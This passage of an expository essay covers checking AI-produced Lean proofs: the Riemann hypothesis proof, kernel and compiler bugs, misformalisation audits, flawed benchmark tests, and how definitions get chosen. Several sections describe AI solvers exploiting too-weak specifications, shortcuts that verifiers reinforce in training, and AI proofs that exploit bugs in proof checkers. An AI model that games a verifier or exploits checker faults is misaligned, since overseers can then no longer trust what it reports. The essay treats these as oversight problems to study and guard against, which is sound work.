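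Changing one letter would have the same effect. If the second condition had ℂ instead of ℕ, it would exclude every s that equals −2(n + 1) for some *complex* number n, which is every s, since n can be −s/2 − 1. Lean would still accept the altered statement, and a beginner could prove it in a few minutes.

Buzzard gave a similar example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a Xena blog post from 12 November 2026. He stated Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers and deliberately didn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. He thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake.

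### Where the line came from

The formal statement dates from a 2023 change to Mathlib, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, whose description ends, "Just for fun, we also add a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis." The statement could be short because Mathlib already defined `riemannZeta`, and most of the statement's meaning is in that definition.

Mathlib can't define ζ by the series, which covers only part of the plane. Loeffler and Stoll describe how the library gets round this. In outline, it starts with a related function,

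Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s),

where an integral gives Λ₀ a finite value for every s. Dividing Λ(s) by π^(−s/2)·Γ(s/2) then gives ζ(s). (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers.)

In Lean, anything divided by zero is 0, and this convention affects ζ at several points:

- At s = 1, the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 0, and the rest of the formula comes to about −0.98.
- At −2, −4 and so on, the gamma function has no finite value and Mathlib sets it to 0. Dividing by it gives 0, which happens to be the right answer.
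- At s = 0, the same convention would give 0, but the right value is −1/2. Mathlib therefore enters −1/2 separately. Without this exception, 0 would be a zero of ζ with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would be false.

Loeffler and Stoll report that the first version of the statement overlooked the point s = 1. This was harmless only because the formula gives about −0.98 there. If it had given 0, as many of Lean's conventions do, s = 1 would have been a false counterexample to the hypothesis. They also warn that an AI could exploit a misstatement.

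A reader can check `riemannZeta` without following its construction. The 2023 change also included proofs that Mathlib's ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and that it equals the series wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, which the statement excludes. A mathematician who reads those two theorems and trusts the kernel therefore knows that Mathlib has the right function. The differentiability theorem also rules out a wrong value at 0, because the function would jump there.

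### Rules for accepting a Lean proof

The Lean community already had rules for claims like Alpöge's in *Did you prove it?*, which asks whether the project compiles, whether the main theorem is part of what compiles, whether it uses only the three standard axioms, and whether the author has proved what they claim. It warns that anybody can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's own versions of several famous statements, including the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to compare the formal statement with the claim.

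Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argued that the Lean community was "not yet equipped" to judge the proofs it was starting to get from outsiders and AI, and had no clear standard of correctness for them. He hadn't known about the page of rules, and called it a good start when somebody linked to it. He asked for *challenge files* that state each target theorem in advance, and for people to test the comparator tool hard before they needed it. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis through a single text box. He thought a wrong statement was a risk in general, but that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had "been thoroughly scrutinized by now".

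Buzzard's post, eight days before the release, reduced the rules to four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to the first three and no to the last:

1. *Is the statement right?* Alpöge proved Mathlib's existing statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all of them got the same export file, a plain record of the complete proof.
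3. *Does the code prove that statement?* The community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, like the one used for the Fermat proof. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, both confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.
4. *Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?* Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the export. They read it as data, so they never ran any code from the original files that might have been malicious.

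Only the first question requires reading mathematics, and for the classical hypothesis people had done that before the proof existed. The release also contained four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ and describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The joint certification doesn't cover the wording of those theorems. Rubinstein (2026) partly fills this gap in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which prints all five statements and explains why they mean what they should.

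### Sutherland's record

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a running log of the checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he compiled every module and that con-leche accepted the export in about three minutes. The Rust checker nanoda took about 28 minutes, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that it ran on 80 threads. Carneiro's checker, Lean4lean, at first stopped on five modules because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. He also rebuilt the whole proof without network access, and the export was byte-for-byte identical to the first.

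The certification lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the kernel's check was still running on 22 November. By then the kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules one at a time, so the discrepancy matters little in practice. According to Maier, Buzzard was still waiting for the complete comparator run.

The log also covers statements that are mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis. One is Robin's inequality, which Maier reports people had derived from Alpöge's theorem with the help of an earlier formalisation. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let γ ≈ 0.577 be Euler's constant. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

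σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every whole number n > 5040.

For n = 10,080, the inequality holds because the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. The condition starts above 5,040 because the inequality fails at n = 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237.

Deriving Robin's inequality from the formal theorem is strong evidence that Mathlib's statement is right, because the inequality doesn't mention ζ. If a wrong definition of `riemannZeta` had made the formal hypothesis too easy, the easy version would be very unlikely to imply a hard fact about divisors. A reader who distrusts complex analysis can check the definitions of a divisor and a logarithm instead. The derived theorem passed its own full comparator run.

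On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. People did not have to read anything new, because the theorem statements were identical to the old ones.

### Bugs in the checkers

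Buzzard's fourth question was a practical concern, because people had found two ways to make Lean appear to prove false theorems that summer.

The first concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel omitted a check in one of its more intricate parts, and the proof relied on that gap. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. De Moura describes the error as a bug in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

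The disproof had also passed nanoda, which people run because it is independent of the official kernel. The nanoda release was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. Lean4lean would have missed the problem too, because Carneiro had copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design. Using several checkers helps catch accidental errors, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. It helps less when an AI can study every checker and construct a proof that exploits a different bug in each. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura advises people to keep using independent checkers and to keep all of them up to date.

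The security company Trail of Bits found the second problem in September while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean displaying a tick beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines. For one operation, Lean's compiled code gave a different result from the operation's logical definition, and a proof that trusted the compiler could use the difference to derive a contradiction. The kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and finished the rest within five days. Any such proof has a fourth item in its list of axioms, so it would have failed the community's rule about the three standard axioms.

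Lean's developers also made larger changes. They simplified the logic to make new checkers easier to write, and the Kernel Arena on Lean's website grew to 36 checkers, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, also wanted a checker with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and he created con-leche shortly before Alpöge's release. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, both have such proofs, which assume the axioms of set theory. The proofs rule out false theorems caused by faults in Lean's logic as well as by bugs in the program. Somebody had to specify only once what counts as a false theorem in Lean.

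Breitner adds that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

### Accepted but not yet understood

By early December the people best placed to judge Lean proofs regarded the hypothesis as proved, and no checker had rejected Alpöge's proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (quoted in IBTimes Australia).

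Those rules come close to the years of reading, retelling and use that De Millo and colleagues thought made mathematicians trust a theorem. The retelling has hardly begun. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page account that covers only the zeta function and still depends on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told reporters that he was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

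The checks matter for oversight because they didn't depend on understanding the proof. No human had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, yet people could accept an AI's proof within a day. This is good evidence that stating a task can be far easier than doing it. It is also about as favourable a case as possible, because the conjecture was famous, its definitions were already in a heavily used library, several equivalents were known, and the formal statement was written three years before anyone had a proof to promote.

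### Statements without a history

A new theorem usually has none of these advantages. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow treated proofs of obscure theorems from preprints as a harder problem than proofs of famous conjectures, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem is the one in the paper. The two differ in some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Roughly 290 of the papers came with Lean code, and Buzzard counted about 38 of those whose code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

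Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem answers the original question. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics, exists mathematically, and described the result as part of another Clay prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the Lean code establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, running more checkers on the proof won't make it answer the official problem.

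Even an old and famous statement can take a lot of reading if the library lacks the definitions. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions specify these groups. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptions.

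He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the list is right. This is reasonable for some errors, because if a definition had left out a group, the classification would have been false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But if a definition let in every simple group, the classification would be trivially true, just as the Riemann hypothesis would be with ℂ in place of ℕ. Somebody would have to find that mistake by reading the 5,600 lines or by testing the definitions on groups mathematicians already know.

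## How often specifications miss what was meant

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement whose meaning differs from the intended claim. The theorem in Axiom's classification would be one if a definition it used let in every simple group. Several teams have counted such errors in existing collections of mathematical statements, software tests and answer keys. They report rates from 14% to 59%, though the highest comes from tasks that the auditors picked because AI models kept failing them.

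### Too weak, too strong, or about something else

A specification is *too weak* if it accepts everything people wanted and also some things they didn't, like the greatest common divisor check that accepted 2. It is *too strong* if it rejects outputs that people would have been happy with. If it accepts unwanted outputs and also rejects wanted ones, it is *about something else*. For a theorem, "too weak" means the formal statement follows from the intended claim but doesn't imply it, and "too strong" means the reverse. If neither implies the other, the formal statement is about something else.

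The first Lean version of one of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems was too strong. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether at least one sum of a member of one set and a member of the other must be composite, meaning a product of two smaller numbers. The Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant the question for large N, as any number theorist would have assumed.

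Such a mistake can look like a success for AI. Many benchmarks let an AI prove or disprove a conjecture, and an AI could have "disproved" Green's with a single line of arithmetic.

The same mistake can make one theorem too weak and another too strong. A Lean definition said that a polynomial has odd coefficients if the coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every natural number i. But every power above a polynomial's degree has coefficient 0, which is even, as x³ does in x² + x + 1, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about *all* such polynomials would have been vacuously true, and any claim that one exists would have been false.

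### An audit of formal statements

Both examples come from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the collection has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, and that contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations.

| Origin of the error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's grammar | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
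| Lean's conventions for numbers and other objects | 103 | Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| Mistranslation | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 | "For large N" |
| Misreporting in the literature | 15 | "Equal to" where an earlier paper had "at most" |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 | A missing upper bound |

The top three rows account for 87% of the errors. Someone who knows Lean and carefully compares the statement with its source has a fair chance of catching these. The other 39 errors are harder to catch because the Lean matches the source and the problem is in the source itself.

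These counts don't give an error rate, since they depend on how hard people looked. A better figure comes from an audit of 100 statements that the team had sampled at random from everything except the open problems. It found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources:

- Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
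- Three were weaker than the intended claim.

*Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a lower bound. Because the sample was only 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Half the sample consisted of textbook results and supporting statements (such as sanity checks on definitions), which people are less likely to get wrong, so the rate for research problems may be higher.

The errors had survived a fairly careful process. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, and several experts, including Buzzard, audited the general setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. More than a third of the collection consists of test statements and basic facts about its definitions, which contributors are encouraged to prove to expose bad definitions.

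Fixing a statement often means changing one line. For Green's problem, "for every N" became "for every large enough N". But the team never corrects a published snapshot of the benchmark, because scores on it would stop being comparable, so an error remains until the next version. Four statements in the audited set are unprovable, so no system can score above 96% on it.

### Correct proofs of the wrong Erdős problem

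Only three of the 100 audited statements were too weak. The share of proofs that miss the intended problem can be much larger, because an AI is far more likely to prove a statement that is too easy. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 open problems have statements that are too weak, and that an AI proves all 30 of them but only 1% of the rest. It then has about 40 proofs, and three-quarters of them miss the intended problem, even if the AI wasn't trying to cheat.

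*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open on a website of Erdős's questions. An AI checker narrowed the answers to 212, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They judged 137 wrong and 63 correct, but only 13 of the correct answers addressed the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 (79%) solved a different problem, often a trivial one.

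Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so these weren't errors of translation into Lean. Most came from ambiguous terms. The website states its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, which chose different but equally legitimate meanings for words like "convolution". In other cases the website's version contained a copying error, or Erdős himself had written the problem down wrongly. The team spent the most time checking whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't help with either check.

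Erdős Problem 728 has an easy answer as written because a condition is missing. The task is, roughly, to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b is greater than n + C·log n for a given constant C. If a and b both equal n, both expressions are (n!)², so one divides the other, and 2n is greater than n + C·log n once n is large. The statement should also have said that a + b exceeds n by no more than a fixed multiple of log n, which rules this answer out for large n. The omission matters because *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people recognised an AI system as having solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature.

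Sometimes the AI proves a version of a problem that Erdős did pose, but not the one mathematicians care about. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat site whether this was a big deal, Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had posed two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, which was in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra condition, but by luck the proof didn't use it.

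Headline counts of solved problems can include results that don't settle the problem as it was meant. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that its best agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the nine are Lean statements belonging to seven problems, and counts four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the agent settled only some of the parts or only a variant.

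The seventh, problem 741, depends on the word "density", which means the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share doesn't approach a fixed value as you count higher, so mathematicians use an upper and a lower density instead. One part of the problem therefore has three formal versions. The agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density, while the one with lower density is still open.

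Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid these problems in their benchmark of 68 conjectures. Bloom chose between competing Lean versions himself and reviewed the 18 statements that an AI had translated. If a problem wasn't well posed, he picked the question that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest one. His checking is probably about as good as anyone can manage for Erdős problems, and it relies on having someone who has spent years cataloguing them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures in the standard test and five across all their attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

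### Who wrote the Navier–Stokes statement

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of this Clay prize problem lists four alternatives, labelled A to D, and OpenAI claimed C and D, the two about breakdown. The proof doesn't decide A and B, which state that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts.

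OpenAI published a Lean proof at the same time. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the statement from the collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the statement therefore existed before anyone had a proof to promote. Mathematicians also used the collection's existing statements to confirm two other results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

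The statement had therefore been through the collection's usual review, the same kind that missed at least 14 errors in a sample of 100. After OpenAI used it, many more people had a reason to read it closely.

Outsiders mostly seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the formal statement. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, says that mathematicians now use Lean as a kind of time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. In the comments, one reader asked how much confidence the Lean proof justified. Another, who had talked to better-informed people, replied that bugs in Lean were rare, that a wrongly coded statement was more likely, and that "presumably" someone had checked it carefully by now. A third objected that people who don't know Lean can't tell what they have formalised.

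*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* puts more emphasis on the speed. OpenAI verified its 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours, while an old rule of thumb for formalising by hand, adjusted for research-level mathematics, gives about 132,800 hours of work. One commenter replied that the bottleneck had moved to the question "did I write down the right thing?" The commenter thought that proofs that take less work would help with this too, because people can try out a statement, see what follows from it, and revise it. Formal Conjectures finds many of its errors this way.

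### Two compression programs

Software specifications have similar gaps, which ordinary tests often cover. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, would hold for a program that merely copies its input, a compressor that makes every file longer, or one that writes a private format no other software can open. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor has produced. A decompressor also has to handle files from elsewhere, some of them damaged or malicious, and the evidence that lean-zip does so correctly comes from zlib's tests.

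In *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, July 2026), the programmer Adam Langley describes a smaller experiment. He wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard (zstd), a newer compression format. Without a compressor, he could not prove that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, so he chose to specify the table at the centre of the format instead.

Each row of this table is a *state*, which consists of a symbol, a number of bits to read, and a starting value. The decompressor outputs the symbol, reads that many bits from the file, and adds them to the starting value to get the number of the next row. The file doesn't contain the table. It contains only the frequencies of the symbols, and the decompressor has to build exactly the table that the published standard prescribes. Langley's theorem says that any table his program builds has four properties:

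1. It has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for its frequency.
3. Every possible next step leads to a row that exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each row of the table, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead there.

Several AI models could prove this in about 20 minutes, but they had to change some of his code. A fast decompressor relies on these properties, which in most languages would be written as comments, if at all.

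But the four properties don't determine the table. If you swap any two rows of a correct table, all four still hold, because none of them depends on row order. In Langley's 16-row example, row 0 has the symbol A and row 3 has D, so a decompressor with those rows swapped would output D when it should output A. All of the about 21 trillion ways to order the 16 rows satisfy the theorem, but only one matches the standard. Langley also tested his program on the three sample tables in the standard, and a program that put the rows in the wrong order would almost certainly fail those tests. A round-trip theorem like lean-zip's could miss the swap, because a compressor and decompressor that built the same wrong table would still recover every file.

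Formally verified systems can still have bugs in what their proofs leave out. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three formally verified systems that run across several computers. Most were at the boundary between the verified code and the unverified code around it, where the proof relied on a false assumption. Three were in the specifications, and none were in the verified protocols themselves.

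De Moura reports a more recent case, in which researchers using Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia, a protocol for getting several computers to agree. The inconsistency had gone undetected across two separate tools.

### Tests and answer keys

Most AI training and evaluation uses simpler verifiers than Lean, such as software tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects, in which tests decide whether an AI's change to the code is correct. It is called "Verified" because professional developers screened the tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that AI models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

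The auditors chose tasks that models failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the total. An audit of failures can find tests that are too strong, because they reject good solutions, but it would mostly miss tests that are too weak, because they let bad solutions pass. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and judged about 30% of its 731 tasks to be flawed.

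Answer keys have the same problem. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each question has a definite answer that a program can check, and the experts who wrote the questions believed they knew the answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the questions, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 questions to 43.

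Open problems have no answer key, so benchmarks of them often need a custom verifier for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how two benchmarks check answers. HorizonMath requires an exact formula and accepts one that matches a known numerical value to high precision. An AI could pass this check by submitting the number itself, so the benchmark also uses an AI judge to reject hard-coded constants. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate verifier program for each of its 50 problems, and in July 2026 Epoch withdrew two problems because their verifiers couldn't be relied on to recognise correct solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean because, they say, custom verifiers are laborious to write and easy to get wrong.

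### How the errors came to light

AI solvers found many of these errors. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove everything in Formal Conjectures. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. For instance, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918, which led people to notice that two old papers state the problem differently.

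But exploiting an error doesn't always take a strong solver. A student could find the counterexample to Green's problem at N = 1, or the trick of setting a and b equal to n in problem 728. In such cases the AI helps mainly by trying thousands of obscure statements that no person has yet read carefully. People also find errors without any solver. Several attempts to state problem 978 in Lean led to a more precise version, with conditions that the original had left out, and Fonseca and colleagues found errors by reading and testing code.

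A specification that is too strong can go unnoticed while solvers are weak, because their failure suggests that the task is hard. People began to suspect the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified once models were good enough that they were expected to pass. On an open problem, even a strong solver's failure is little evidence that the specification is at fault. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required form, and nobody knows which ones.

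When a specification is too weak, the solver still succeeds, so someone has to check the successes to find the error. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect every claimed solution of an open problem by hand. That is practical for a few dozen proofs, but training an AI may produce millions of accepted answers. If the verifier accepts a shortcut during training, the shortcut is reinforced, and people may never see a single example of it.

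A suspiciously easy proof is a useful warning that a problem may be misstated, but not every misstated problem has one. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as written, and the problem wasn't trivial. The website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Feng and colleagues learned only from outside experts that the paper misstated the problem Erdős had meant.

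## Choosing definitions, which no proof checker can certify

The auditors of Formal Conjectures could call 14 statements unfaithful because they could compare each one with its source. People who introduce a new concept have no such source and must decide what the concept should be, and a proof checker can't verify that they chose well.

### What the kernel checks in a definition

Lean's kernel checks that a definition is well formed and has the type its author gave it. It can't check whether the definition is true, because a definition isn't a claim. A definition only names an expression that people could write out in full, so even a silly one can't lead to a contradiction.

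Suppose someone calls a whole number *purple* if it leaves remainder 5 when divided by 12. The product of two purple numbers is never purple, since 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves remainder 1. This theorem is as valid as any in Mathlib, but nobody needs it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives a simpler example in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, but it doesn't assess whether a result is interesting, which is also a criterion for publication in a journal.

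A definition can fail to match an accepted notion, like the "prime" that meant "even", or match it exactly and still be of little use. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) examines the work of an AI agent that made up a name for "n is less than the dimension of X". The name was accurate, but it made some proofs harder because Lean's automatic simplifier works from the way a statement is written and couldn't recognize the inequality under its new name.

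A concept that people invent may have no established definition for the formal one to match. Peter Woit discusses an example in *Formalization of QFT?*, his comment on a Lean project about quantum field theory. Physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, so the project took one from a textbook. Woit objects that this definition doesn't apply to the theories that matter in fundamental physics, and that in four or more dimensions it allows only theories without interactions. He thinks progress will need a different definition. Lean's kernel can't settle this disagreement, because the project's proof is valid whichever side is right.

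### What is a polyhedron?

The best-known study of how mathematicians arrive at a definition is *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which appeared as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. It is a dialogue between a teacher and a class, and its footnotes trace the real history. The class discusses a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

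V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The obvious definition of a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygons. But several solids fit that definition and break the formula:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at one corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
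| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

The frame has four pieces of wood, each with a front, back, inner and outer face, for a total of 16 faces.

The pupils suggest several repairs. One, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*, is to change the definition so that the awkward solids no longer count. For example, they can require that exactly two polygons meet at every edge, and that a path along the surface can lead from any polygon to any other without passing through a corner. This excludes the joined tetrahedra and the hollow cube, but not the frame, so they need another condition. One pupil takes this to the extreme and defines a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The formula is then true by definition and gives no information about solids.

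Another repair keeps the definition and restricts the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That is safe but narrower than necessary, because the theorem also holds for some solids with dents. An L-shaped block, for example, has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

Lakatos prefers to look at what the proof needs. In 1813 Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued roughly as follows:

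1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. F has gone down by 1, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every polygon is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face. The total stays the same again.
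4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The frame fails at step 1 because nobody can stretch it flat after removing one face. So the class calls a polyhedron *simple* if step 1 works for it, and the theorem holds for simple polyhedra. Nobody would have thought of this definition before seeing the proof.

Later mathematicians still counted the frame as a polyhedron and changed the formula to V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of tunnels through the solid. A cube has no tunnels and the frame has one, so the general formula covers both, and the frame is no longer an exception. The formula requires that the surface be in one piece and that no face have a hole in it. The condition on faces matters because if the frame's front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and Euler's original formula appears to hold.

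Lean would accept every one of these definitions. It would reject any proof of Euler's formula under the obvious definition, but it would accept a proof under each of the others, including the one-line proof under the definition that assumes the formula. Lean could help the class see what follows from each definition, but the class would still have to choose one.

The mathematician William Thurston explains what such choices are for in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He measured progress by how much better people understand mathematics. He described several ways of thinking about a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent or the speed of a moving point. They are formally equivalent, but they help with different problems.

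The philosopher Jamie Tappenden argued in essays published in 2008 that calling a definition "natural" is more than a matter of taste, because later mathematics can bear it out. One of his examples is the prime numbers. At school, a prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Mathematicians also use another property: if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. For whole numbers the two are equivalent. But they come apart among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers and

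6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

Apart from changes of sign, 2 has no factors there except 1 and itself, so it is prime by the school definition. But it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor, so it isn't prime by the definition about products. Mathematicians now use the second definition as the general one because more of the theory works with it. The two definitions agree on every whole number, so checking them on whole numbers would give no reason to prefer either.

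### The liquid tensor experiment

In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) describe how they handled definitions in the liquid tensor experiment, a large Lean project. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had asked for a machine check of a theorem he thought might be his most important. He wanted the check because he had struggled to keep all the theorem's objects in his head. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists finished the work in July 2022.

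The theorem is one line of Lean, and its conclusion is that certain groups called *Ext* are zero. For groups A and B, the elements of Ext¹(A, B) correspond to the ways of building a larger group that contains B and leaves A when you ignore B. If A and B are both clocks with two hours, you can combine them into a pair of two-hour clocks or a single clock with four hours, so Ext¹(A, B) has two elements.

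Commelin and Topaz point out that an "evil" contributor could have defined Ext to be zero everywhere. The theorem would then be trivially true, and its one line of Lean would look the same.

Their method, *spec driven development*, starts with what a definition should do. A contributor names the object they need and lists the properties it should have. Lean lets them put the placeholder `sorry` where the definition and the proofs will go, so colleagues can use the properties immediately. People then break each placeholder into smaller parts until somebody can fill them in. For Ext, the list included two requirements:

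- Ext⁰(X, Y) is the group of maps from X to Y.
- If X₂ is built from X₁ and X₃, the Ext groups of all three form a *long exact sequence*. One consequence is that if Ext¹(X₃, Y) is zero, every map from X₁ to Y extends to X₂.

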